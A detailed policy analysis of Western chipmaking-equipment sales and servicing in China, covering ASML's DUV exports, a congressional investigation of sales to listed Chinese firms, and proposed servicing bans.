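The Hindustan Times quotes an unattributed estimate that Chinese fabs had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cited the Financieele Dagblad for a figure of more than 300, and added that Chinese manufacturers had bought over $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026.

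Both articles refer to DUV machines in general, but the estimates almost certainly cover only immersion machines. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024. If 59% of them went to China, Chinese fabs received nearly 250 that year, none of them EUV. A total of 340 would be too low to include all the dry machines that China bought before and after 2024.

If the estimate refers to immersion machines, it fits the sales figures fairly well. Chinese fabs would have added more than 170 since the end of 2023. About 90 of these came in 2024, which leaves 80 or more for 2025 and most of 2026. China's purchases would then have slowed to about 40 a year after 2024. ASML's worldwide sales of immersion machines hardly changed, at 131 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

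Reports in 2023 gave a much higher figure, saying ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025. That came from a mistranslation, ASML told Tom's Hardware (*ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*, 2023). The 600 was ASML's target for how many machines it could make per year for the whole world.

China has been trying to build its own immersion machines. A 2015 state roadmap set 2025 as the target date, but in October 2025 the Select Committee wrote that China had not yet produced a commercially viable one. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, was leading an effort to mass-produce them. ASML's shares fell by about 10% in two days, according to Euronext's version of the story. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* notes that analysts have questioned how quickly China can increase production.

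### Whether machines for older chips make advanced ones

China has no EUV machines in production, so it makes its advanced chips on immersion machines. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML's installed machines produce all of these chips, including the Kirin 9030 that SMIC makes for Huawei with its N+3 process. SMIC also uses its DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend 950, an AI processor.

It is harder to show that the machines used to make advanced chips are ones that ASML sold for older chips. SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022, before China's largest purchases, so it must have had suitable machines by then. Those machines may account for much of its advanced production since.

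Fedasiuk and Torres write that SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips and using it for 7-nanometre ones, but the article they cite is about a Chinese-made machine, so the example is not evidence about ASML's exports. They also cite a Financial Times report from December 2025 that China had increased its output of AI chips by upgrading older ASML machines. This is better evidence that a machine's original specification does not determine which chips it will make, but weaker evidence of diversion, since a fab can upgrade a machine it has owned for years.

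Advanced production needs surprisingly few machines, so the size of China's orders does not settle the question either. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and 40% of them work, SMIC would need about 50,000 wafers. At about 120 exposures per wafer, that is 6 million exposures. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that a machine running nonstop could do about 2.4 million a year. Even at a third of that rate, fewer than ten machines would be enough.

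This is a rough calculation, and phone processors would add to the total. But it means that even if Chinese companies bought nearly all of the 90 machines in 2024 for older chips and memory, as they said, a small number of diverted machines could still matter a great deal. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7-nanometre wafers, but Chinese fabs would have to use almost all of the machines for advanced logic and run them close to their theoretical limit.

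China's chip output suggests that most of the machines were not used to make advanced logic chips, at least until 2025. The Select Committee found only limited growth since 2020 in China's capacity to make such chips, while its share of the market for older chips kept rising. The American government estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. An outside analysis put the figure at 800,000, but Fedasiuk and Torres write that most of those chips came from a stock of wafers that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. New machines take time to reach full production, so the effect of the 2024 purchases may not yet have been visible.

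China also has plenty of ordinary demand for the machines. The Hindustan Times reported that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

CXMT, one of the companies that stockpiled machines, makes ordinary DRAM but plans to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory. Some analysts think a shortage of this memory is the main limit on China's output of AI chips. A machine in a memory fab could therefore help Chinese AI more than another machine at SMIC.

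### Low yields and the technical ceiling

Low yields make advanced chips expensive, but a company with enough machines and money can compensate by processing more wafers. Fedasiuk and Torres note that SMIC and Huawei have been willing to bear the cost. A large stock of immersion machines is therefore useful to them.

But more machines of the same kind cannot print finer patterns. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. ASML told the Select Committee that its newer immersion models could reach 3 to 5 nanometres only in combination with advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable". ASML has a commercial interest in saying this, but the physics of multipatterning supports its claim, and the 1980i aligns patterns less accurately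 than the newer models.

Fedasiuk and Torres are less confident that the ceiling will hold, because SMIC is developing a 5-nanometre process despite the cost. If Dai is right, further sales of the 1980i would let China make more chips of roughly the present generation but would not help it catch up with companies that use EUV. This would still worry American policymakers, because AI developers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

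Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to control lithography machines based on what the machines can do, regardless of what the buyer says it will make. Regulators would set thresholds for properties such as aperture and overlay. They also propose a country-wide presumption of denial and an end to maintenance of the more capable immersion machines already in China. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that this would reduce ASML's revenue, cause friction with the Dutch and probably lead China to retaliate. Chinese companies might try to import the parts and assemble the machines themselves, but Fedasiuk and Torres think this would be much harder than buying a complete one.

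A looser overlay limit in the Dutch regulation would have covered the 1980i, but it would also have affected the 28-nanometre fabs that use the machine. Fedasiuk and Torres say their proposal would spare some immersion machines, and they let regulators decide which. There may be no good threshold for the 1980i, because the same machine can make both 28-nanometre and more advanced chips.

### ASML's revenue from China since 2025

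News reports give China's share of ASML's 2025 sales as either 29% or 33%. Both are correct, but they are shares of different totals. ASML states that customers in China accounted for 29.1% of its total net sales, which include servicing and upgrades. Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing* shows that the 33% is China's share of net system sales, which cover only the machines.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
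| Total net sales | €28.3 billion | €32.7 billion |
| China's share of total net sales | 36.1% (about €10.2 billion) | 29.1% (about €9.5 billion) |
| Net system sales | €21.8 billion | €24.5 billion |
| China's share of net system sales | 41% (about €8.9 billion) | 33% (about €8.1 billion) |

Chinese customers paid ASML about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades in 2025, which accounts for the difference between the two amounts for that year. China provided about a sixth of ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades but a third of its revenue from machines, so including servicing and upgrades lowers China's overall share.

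Caixin's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) and IO+ both mistakenly give the 33% as a share of total sales. Applying that share to the total of €32.7 billion gives €10.8 billion, which is €1.3 billion too high.

ASML expected China's share to fall to about 20% of total sales in 2026. In January, when the company forecast total sales of €34–39 billion, this implied €7–8 billion from China, a large drop from 2025. But demand for AI chips increased sales of EUV machines to other countries, and ASML had raised its forecast to €43–45 billion by July (ASML 2026). In October it narrowed the range to €44–45 billion. It still expected about 20% to come from China, which now meant roughly €9 billion, only slightly less than in 2025.

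ASML's sales to China vary a great deal from quarter to quarter. Bakolia's *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* puts China's share of system sales at 14% in the second quarter of 2026 and 23% in the third, when system sales totalled €8.4 billion. China therefore accounted for about €1.9 billion in the third quarter, more than double the amount in the second. The Hindustan Times gives China's share of "revenue" for the first nine months as 19%, probably also referring to system sales.

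## Sales to Chinese companies on American lists

ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA gave sales data to a congressional investigation of China's equipment purchases. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 7 October 2025, found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had sharply increased their sales to Chinese companies on American lists, while the American firms' sales to those companies fell. More than half of the increase came from ASML, whose main product no American firm makes, so the increase may be only partly backfilling, in which foreign firms replace American suppliers.

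### How the committee counted

The House Select Committee on the CCP spent eleven months on its investigation, which covered each firm's fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and the first part of 2025. The committee assumed the firms' figures were accurate and gave each firm a chance to respond to the findings. It did not publish the underlying documents, so outsiders can check the totals only against one another and against the firms' accounts.

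The committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates, so changes in exchange rates do not show up as growth. It did not adjust for the firms' different fiscal years. ASML's fiscal 2024 was the calendar year, while Tokyo Electron's ended in March 2024, so the two overlap by only three months.

The committee measured sales to restricted companies (those on any of three American lists, and their known affiliates) in two ways. "Restricted at the time of sale" counts a sale only if the buyer was already on a list. "Restricted as of February 2025" counts every sale since 2022 to a company that was on a list by that date, even if the sale came first. For example, the chipmaker SwaySure was added to the Entity List in December 2024, so a tool it bought in 2023 counts only under the second measure.

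The choice of measure changes the result a great deal. These are the shares of worldwide revenue that came from restricted companies in fiscal 2024:

| | Restricted at the time of sale | Restricted as of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

Applied Materials is missing from this comparison because it supplied data on a different basis. The American firms Lam and KLA sold little to companies that Washington had already listed, while the allied firms ASML and Tokyo Electron depended on those companies far more. But relative to their size, the American firms sold about as much as the allied ones to the wider group of companies that Washington had listed by early 2025.

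Only the first measure can show whether a seller disregarded a listing, because the second relies on hindsight. But the first changes whenever the US government adds a company to a list.

A footnote in the committee's report also contradicts the main text. According to the main text, the American firms' sales to companies restricted at the time of sale fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, but the footnote gives a 16% increase. The footnote probably swaps the two measures, because the percentages in the main text match the dollar amounts there.

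### Where the $38 billion went

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five firms in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of that spending. The total covers everything the firms sold in China, including servicing and tools for older chips, although Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) calls it "sophisticated gear".

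China provided 39% of the five firms' revenue in 2024, up from about 25% in 2022. The same figures imply that their revenue outside China fell by about 13%. This fits some toolmakers' explanation that they filled old Chinese orders when customers elsewhere cut their spending.

The American firms relied on China about as much as their allied competitors did. China accounted for 36% of ASML's sales. The committee's figures imply shares of about 42% for Lam and 38% for Applied Materials and KLA combined. Tokyo Electron's share works out at about 44%, based on the total sales in Stock Analysis' *Tokyo Electron Income Statement* (2026).

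The large difference is in who the Chinese customers were. The dollar amounts in the first column of the table are partly calculated from the committee's percentages and the firms' accounts. "Restricted" means restricted at the time of sale.

| Fiscal 2024 | Revenue from China | China's share of all revenue | Sales to restricted companies | Their share of China revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | about $20.6 billion | 39% | $786 million | 4% |
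| Tokyo Electron | about $5.8 billion | 44% | $1.23 billion | 21% |
| ASML | about $11.6 billion | 36% | $2.98 billion | 26% |
| All five | $38 billion | 39% | $5.0 billion | 13% |

Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted companies than the three American firms combined, although its revenue from China was less than a third of theirs. This is good evidence that American rules held back American firms and left non-American firms largely free.

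But about 87% of the $38 billion came from companies that were not on any list when they bought. If the Netherlands and Japan had stopped all sales to listed companies in 2024, China would have lost access to about $4.2 billion of equipment and services, and unlisted companies could have kept buying. This is one reason the committee prefers country-wide controls.

The committee alleged no illegal sales, and American firms could legally have made some of the $4.2 billion in sales themselves. Of the three lists, only the Entity List restricts exports, and BIS licensed many sales to SMIC, which was on it. The committee counts the memory maker CXMT as restricted because it is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, but CXMT was not on the Entity List when the report appeared. The separate rule on advanced fabs still required American firms to get a licence to supply CXMT's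 advanced production.

### Testing the backfilling claim

The American firms' sales to restricted companies fell by 56% to $786 million, which implies a drop of about $1.0 billion from about $1.8 billion in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to these companies more than tripled to $4.2 billion, which implies a rise of at least $2.8 billion from at most $1.4 billion in 2022. Even if ASML and Tokyo Electron had gained every sale the American firms lost, that would explain little more than a third of their increase.

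This simple comparison probably understates what the American firms lost, because without the restrictions their sales to these companies would probably have grown along with the rest of the Chinese market. If those sales had grown by 66%, like the five firms' total revenue from China, they would have reached about $3.0 billion in 2024, $2.2 billion more than the actual figure.

The measure also misses some lost sales. The United States added the memory maker YMTC to the Entity List in December 2022, so most of what American firms sold to it that year does not count as sales to a restricted company, and the measure does not record any later drop.

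The allied side of the calculation is more reliable. Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies were $1.23 billion in 2024, so they cannot have risen by more than that since 2022. At least $1.6 billion of the increase must therefore have come from ASML. ASML competes with American firms in some smaller product lines, but it mostly sells lithography machines, which no American firm could have sold under any rules. Its increase in sales to restricted companies coincided with the surge in its sales of immersion machines to China.

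Some of the increase came from Washington listing more companies, not from new business. In December 2022 it listed YMTC and PXW, a Huawei-linked maker of advanced logic chips. If Tokyo Electron had sold YMTC $300 million of tools every year, those sales would add nothing to the committee's first measure for 2022 and $300 million for 2024. This effect could be large, because YMTC was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, but the committee published no sales figures for individual customers.

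### The 50% figure

Restricted companies accounted for roughly 16% of ASML and Tokyo Electron's revenue from China in 2022 and 24% in 2024. The 50% growth that the committee reports is the increase in this share, not in the two firms' total revenue from China.

ASML and Tokyo Electron's total revenue from China must have at least doubled between 2022 and 2024, since their sales to restricted companies more than tripled while those companies' share of the total grew by half. If that share had stayed at 16%, the two firms would have sold restricted companies about $2.8 billion of equipment and services in 2024, at least twice as much as in 2022. Only the remaining $1.4 billion of 2024 sales comes from the growth in restricted companies' share, and that includes sales to customers that Washington relabelled.

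Much of the growth therefore needs an explanation that applies to both listed and unlisted buyers. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024, suggests that Chinese companies stockpiled equipment because they expected tighter controls. ASML's chief executive told investors in July 2024 that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, and a Lam executive described similar stockpiling a month later.

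According to CSIS, the three American firms' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is partly an estimate. The firms lost sales to particular customers because of the rules, but their revenue from China as a whole kept growing.

### Tokyo Electron as the real test

Unlike ASML, Tokyo Electron competes with American toolmakers in its main business. Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) names Applied Materials as its main competitor. If Japanese firms have been taking over sales that American firms had to give up, Tokyo Electron's figures are the most likely to show it.

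The best evidence for backfilling comes from PXW. The committee found that PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron, but not of any of the American firms. A fab needs etching and deposition tools, which Lam and Applied Materials could not sell to PXW without a licence after December 2022. Tokyo Electron may well have supplied them instead, but the committee did not report what PXW bought or when.

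The trend from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2024 fits less well. Tokyo Electron's sales to companies that were already restricted rose, but their share of its revenue from China fell from 24.6% to 21.3%, so its sales to other Chinese companies must have grown faster. The share fell even though YMTC and PXW counted as restricted for all of fiscal 2024 and only the last few months of fiscal 2023.

Sales grew fastest to companies that Washington had not yet listed but would list by February 2025. These sales rose from about 23% to 30% of Tokyo Electron's revenue from China. American firms could also sell to many of these companies at the time, and Lam did so on a large scale. Tokyo Electron was competing with Lam for this business, and its sales did not depend on Lam being shut out.

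Demand for older technology also increased allied firms' sales to China. Fortune (2023) reported that strong Chinese demand for less advanced machinery had raised China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales from 24% to 43% in a year. American firms could generally sell such tools to fabs making older chips too, unless the buyer was on the Entity List.

Tokyo Electron therefore probably did backfill, but on a scale of hundreds of millions of dollars a year rather than billions. A firmer estimate would need sales by customer and type of tool. Applied Materials' data may also include sales made before a company was listed, because they cover companies that were restricted as of November 2024.

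The study leaves out smaller suppliers that could also have taken over some of the American firms' sales. Fortune reported that Kokusai Electric, another Japanese toolmaker, was expanding in China in 2023. Screen and Ebara in Japan and ASM in the Netherlands also make chipmaking tools, and none of them gave data to the committee.

### What happened after 2024

In December 2024 Washington added SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn to the Entity List. All three were among the top Chinese customers of every toolmaker in the study. The committee found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies in early 2025 seemed to be slightly below their 2024 level, though still above their 2022 level. These sales would have jumped if the two firms had kept selling to the three newly listed companies as before. The allied firms may have been more cautious about these companies than the law required,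 or the customers may have needed fewer tools after their earlier purchases. The dip may also have been due to timing, since the data end in March and April 2025.

Tokyo Electron's own results show a longer decline in China's share of its sales:

| Quarter | China's share |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 43% |
| April–June 2024 | 50% |
| October–December 2024 | 43% |
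| January–March 2025 | 34% |
| January–March 2026 | 27% |

The peak and the latest figure come from Nikkei Asia, as cited in *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs ‘backfire’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tokyo Electron attributed the drop in early 2025 to having shipped some orders a quarter early and to a decline in investment by newer Chinese customers after its peak, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Mark Dougherty, the head of the company's American unit, told Reuters that new regulations were part of the reason for an industry-wide decline in 2025.

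In yen, the decline began later and was small at first. Tokyo Electron's revenue from China was about ¥810 billion in the year to March 2024, according to the committee's figures. Stock Analysis' *Tokyo Electron Limited (FRA:TKY)* gives ¥1.02 trillion for the following year and ¥970 billion for the twelve months to September 2025. The committee's figure of $1.23 billion therefore predates the company's best year in China. If restricted companies' share had stayed at 21%, sales to them in that year would have been about $1.5 billion.

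Losing Chinese business has not hurt Tokyo Electron much. Its total sales in the year to March 2026 were slightly higher than the year before. Hiroshi Kawamoto, its finance chief, expected equipment for advanced chips to make up for the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). Profit rose significantly in the first half of the next fiscal year (dpa-AFX's *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026)).

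Lam's dependence on China has also fallen, though unevenly. China provided 43% of its revenue in the September quarter of 2025, 26% in the June quarter of 2026 and 35%, or $2.89 billion, in the September quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). Lam says American licensing rules have already reduced its sales there. Tokyo Electron probably did not pick up most of that lost business, since China's share of its sales had fallen to 27% by early 2026.

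### Why trade statistics exaggerate the shift

The big American toolmakers kept most of their revenue from China in 2025, though trade statistics seem to show American firms losing the market to rivals. Direct shipments of chipmaking tools from the United States to China fell by 34% that year to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. But Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together booked about $19 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia analysis reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. That is about 8% less than the $20.6 billion implied by the committee's data for 2024.

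The difference arises because the American firms now build many of their tools in Singapore and Malaysia and ship them to China from there. Their revenue also includes servicing, which figures for shipped goods leave out. China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025, according to Index.vn, a Vietnamese site that summarises the same Nikkei analysis. Comparing those totals with direct American exports greatly overstates how much business has moved to allied firms.

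### Chinese competitors

By 2025 Chinese toolmakers were taking business from Japanese firms too. In the year to March 2026, sales to China by the five largest Japanese toolmakers, including Tokyo Electron, fell for the first time, to ¥1.47 trillion. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) puts the fall at 10% in one place and 12% in another. Sales by the three firms that make wafer-processing tools, such as those for deposition, etching and cleaning, fell by nearly 20%.

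China's market for chip equipment was worth $49.3 billion in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, according to industry figures in an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. But Chinese toolmakers' share of spending on wafer-processing tools had risen from 10% in 2021 to 21%. In etching, where Lam and Tokyo Electron compete, their share had risen from 10% to 37%.

Government policy favours Chinese toolmakers. TrendForce cites a report that chipmakers in China must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers. When Lam cannot sell an etcher to a listed company, the company may buy one from Naura or AMEC, China's leading makers of etching tools, rather than from Tokyo Electron. Stricter Japanese rules would not prevent that sale unless the Chinese toolmaker depends on imported parts.

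## Servicing, spare parts and components

Chinese fabs depend on foreign toolmakers long after they buy a machine. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. Immersion lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and Fedasiuk and Torres write that ASML often does this work on site in China.

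Some parts wear out in normal use. An immersion machine gets its light from an excimer laser, for example, and an ASML engineer has to replace the laser when it is exhausted. Fabs also need the manufacturer's software to keep machines running. Some software could also unlock settings useful for multipatterning, and in December 2024 BIS restricted licences for it.

### SMIC South

SMIC South is China's most advanced fab and has the country's largest 7-nanometre production line, according to McGuire. American toolmakers withdrew their staff from such fabs and ended remote support after October 2022, when Washington began to require licences for this work. But SMIC South could still get Dutch and Japanese tools and maintenance. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that allied firms still had staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei.

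SMIC South also gives some idea of how a fab copes when suppliers leave. It almost certainly still has American tools from before the controls. By the time McGuire testified, the fab had gone three years without official support for them but was still making 7-nanometre chips. Its engineers may have learned to maintain the tools themselves, or the fab may have replaced some of them with Japanese or Chinese ones. Losing ASML could be more serious than losing the American suppliers, because no Chinese company yet makes a proven substitute for its immersion machines.

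### What the law requires

Dutch law restricts ASML's exports to China more than its engineers' work there. The list in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) covers the older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML needs a licence to export specially designed parts for these machines, and software and technology for their "use", which in EU export law includes maintenance and repair. It also needs a licence to export any add-on that lets an immersion machine process at least 1% more wafers per hour.

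An engineer already in China who fits a part from local stock exports nothing. The general notes to the EU's control list, which the Dutch regulation adopts, also exempt the minimum technology needed to maintain or repair a machine whose export was authorised.

The Dutch government can still make servicing difficult by refusing licences. ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply parts for them were due to expire at the end of 2024. That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government would not renew them. Washington had threatened to act alone if the Netherlands and Japan did not stop the servicing.

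Two weeks later the Dutch foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning more servicing restrictions, according to the Taipei Times (2024). It said that parts, software and technology for controlled machines already needed licences, and that this now applied to the 1970i and 1980i too. The two reports are compatible, since officials can let a licence lapse without changing any rule. But McGuire's testimony shows that any refusals to renew licences did not end allied servicing at advanced fabs.

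American law limits ASML as well. Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, said in April 2024 that ASML could service restricted machines in China, "but not with U.S. content", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. An ASML engineer at a restricted fab might therefore be free to fit a Dutch part but not an American one. The distinction matters because Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of its light sources, is in California.

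Japan's 2023 controls cover the technology needed to design or make the listed tools, and McGuire says allied controls also extend to parts specially designed for tools under country-wide control. But repair work is largely unrestricted. ChinaTalk reports that Japan and the Netherlands let their companies service tools in Chinese fabs even if they could no longer sell the same tools there.

### ASML's repair centre and its American licence applications

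In its 2024 annual report, ASML highlighted seven repair centres, including one in Beijing. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited news reports that ASML was significantly upgrading the Beijing centre. Parts repaired there do not have to travel to the Netherlands and back, which saves time and may remove the need for an export licence.

In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for American licences to send items to China. The applications named the chipmakers SwaySure and SiEn and ASML's own Chinese repair subsidiaries as end users. When the committee examined the data, BIS had not approved, denied or returned any of these applications.

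The committee concluded that ASML was trying to use its American subsidiaries to meet the full maintenance needs of these fabs. That may be so, but the law requires a company that needs an American part to apply for a licence anyway. The United States added SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List only in December 2024, so ASML must have needed the earlier licences for another reason, perhaps the rule on advanced fabs.

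The two fabs may still have received support even though the applications were not approved, because ASML could generally ship Dutch parts from the Netherlands without asking BIS. The committee objected to the customers ASML was helping. One of them, SwaySure, belongs to a state-owned group in Shenzhen that also owns SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that wants to replace ASML and its competitors.

### How fast output would fall

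Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing would affect machines that China already has. This is a large part of its appeal in Washington, because Chinese companies have stockpiled so many machines. Fedasiuk and Torres argue that without a servicing ban, the existing machines could run indefinitely, which would undermine every other restriction. They want the ban to depend on what a machine can do, so that it would also cover fabs that are not on any American list.

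Estimates of the effect vary, and none comes with a published calculation:

| Source | Expected effect | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk | All the tools stop working | Within a year |
| IO+, naming no author | Yields get worse | 12–18 months |
| McGuire | China probably cannot keep its DUV machines running | No date given |
| ChinaTalk's own view | Fabs do not come to a sudden halt | No date given |

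A ban can have an effect without stopping a machine. Printing 7-nanometre chips with multipatterning requires very accurate alignment, so a poorly maintained machine might become useless for them long before it stopped printing 28-nanometre chips. The ban would then affect advanced production first, as its supporters hope.

But Chinese companies could choose which machines to keep in good condition. Fewer than ten of China's 300 or more immersion machines could in theory print all the logic dies that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026. If fabs took parts from machines making ordinary chips, they might keep a few others in good condition for years. This would be difficult, because the machines belong to different companies and some parts would wear out in all of them. But the Chinese government has strong reasons to organise the effort, and most of the lost production could then be of chips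 for cars and appliances.

### What a ban would cost ASML

IO+ reported in November 2026 that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%. These figures are too high for servicing alone. Chinese customers paid ASML about €1.4 billion for servicing and upgrades in 2025, or 4% of its total sales. Losing 14–15% of revenue that year would have meant losing €4.6–4.9 billion, about half of its sales in China. Dassen was probably describing the effect of the whole MATCH Act, which would also restrict machine sales.

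Other estimates support this reading. In October, IO+ wrote that the usual estimates were $1–1.5 billion for the service revenue at risk and up to $9 billion for all of ASML's sales to China. JPMorgan analysts expected the bill to leave ASML's 2028 revenue about 10% below plan, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten*. In their worst case, ASML would lose half its revenue from servicing advanced machines in China, and about a third of Chinese demand for advanced equipment would disappear.

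ChinaTalk gives a much higher figure, writing that servicing brings allied companies as much as 25% of their income from China alone. Servicing and upgrades worldwide made up 25% of ASML's revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the share was 28%, or €2.5 billion of €8.8 billion, according to ASML (2026).

In 2024, Wennink had said that a ban on servicing some high-end tools would not significantly affect ASML's finances between 2025 and 2030, because it would apply to only a few Chinese fabs. This does not necessarily contradict Dassen, since the ban discussed in 2024 was far narrower than the 2026 bill.

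ASML might find other buyers for machines it could no longer sell to China, as Dassen suggested in April 2026 (Quartz, 2026). It could not replace Chinese service revenue in the same way, but the amount is small for a company of its size. A ban on servicing alone could therefore hurt Chinese fabs a great deal at a modest direct cost to ASML.

The indirect cost of ending service could be higher. According to IO+, Beijing gave itself the power in 2026 to severely punish foreign companies that abandon a contract because of another country's sanctions. A company that stopped servicing machines under contract would be an obvious target.

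### Local staff and dismantled machines

Most of the engineers who service foreign tools in China are Chinese. ChinaTalk writes that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit them locally, and that the industry often uses subcontractors. If the two companies left, fabs could hire the same people at higher salaries. But the fabs would lose official parts and software, as well as the specialists ASML sometimes sends from the Netherlands.

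ChinaTalk expects Chinese fabs to struggle more with parts than with maintenance, though they would have some alternatives. Unauthorised suppliers are common in the industry, and some sell copies based on leaked designs. Beijing RSLaser might be able to provide light sources. It is unclear whether a ban on ASML's work would stop Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton from delivering lasers directly to the fabs.

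A more serious objection is that a ban could help China build its own machines. A lithography veteran who writes under the pseudonym Lithos Graphein told the Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned lithography company. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. Fabs have little reason to dismantle working machines worth tens of millions of dollars, but they would be much more willing to give up ones they could no longer repair.

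Chinese engineers did not need a servicing ban to start studying foreign tools, however. TrendForce (2025) cited reports that China had built a prototype EUV machine by reverse-engineering older ASML tools. The Select Committee also expects SwaySure and related fabs to use their foreign tools to help SiCarrier. A ban would give Chinese companies more machines and experienced people to learn from, but they already have access to both.

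Taking a machine apart also does not show how to manufacture it. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on security policy, argues that much of ASML's knowledge is hard to transfer, including how to make the subsystems work together, what it learned by trial and error, and how to maintain the machines at a competitive level. This supports a ban in one respect, since Chinese companies lack that experience and would find it hard to maintain ASML's machines without its help.

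Threatening to ban servicing may be more useful than banning it. As long as ASML's engineers service machines in China, Chinese fabs have less reason to pay for a repair industry of their own, and the American and Dutch governments have something to withhold. Once the engineers leave, that influence shrinks as Chinese companies learn to manage without them. But the threat already gives China a reason to prepare, and delaying a ban gives it more time to do so.

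### General Prohibition 10

McGuire and the Select Committee propose that Washington use General Prohibition 10, a rule in the American export regulations, to restrict allied servicing without new legislation or the allies' consent. The rule forbids anyone to sell, use or service an item under American jurisdiction while knowing that a violation of the regulations has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with that item. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable.

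They want BIS to issue guidance saying that China's advanced fabs have probably acquired tools or parts illegally, or are likely to make chips in violation of the controls. Any company that serviced tools in those fabs would then be on notice and would need an American licence. McGuire would apply this to fabs on the Entity List that are subject to the strictest version of the foreign direct product rule. He suggests exempting allies that adopt equivalent restrictions.

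The proposed guidance would make an assumption about whole fabs, but the prohibition applies to particular items. If an advanced fab has obtained an American etcher illegally, that is a reason to forbid anyone to service the etcher, but it does not show that the fab's immersion machine was also obtained illegally. ASML may have shipped that machine with a valid licence or at a time when it needed none. The Select Committee did not look for illegal sales, so its investigation provides no evidence that any particular machine was sold illegally. American officials also cannot inspect the fabs without China's permission.

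The argument about illegal chips is somewhat stronger, because SMIC openly makes processors for Huawei and the United States claims jurisdiction over many chips made with American equipment. But even if making those chips broke American rules, BIS would still have to explain why that made it illegal to service a Dutch machine that had been exported lawfully.

The guidance might work even if its legal basis were weak. ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American components, so their lawyers might advise them to leave the fabs rather than challenge the rule in court. The Dutch and Japanese governments would probably see the guidance as another attempt to override their laws, this time based on unproven violations.

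The committee also suggests an exception under which BIS could license servicing needed to ensure the integrity of a controlled item, such as "some lithography machines". This could weaken the measure, because Chinese fabs probably need foreign help most with those machines.

### Components for Chinese toolmakers

China's own toolmakers also depend on foreign suppliers. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the Select Committee. These include vacuum pumps, gas-delivery units, precision stages that move the wafer, and radio-frequency power generators.

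The United States has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American components unless BIS grants a licence. Dutch and Japanese companies may still sell them most parts. They need a licence for parts specially designed for a tool under country-wide control, but a standard vacuum pump that fits many kinds of machine does not normally count as such a part. McGuire says that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of these subsystems, so a Chinese company that loses its American supplier can often turn to a Japanese one.

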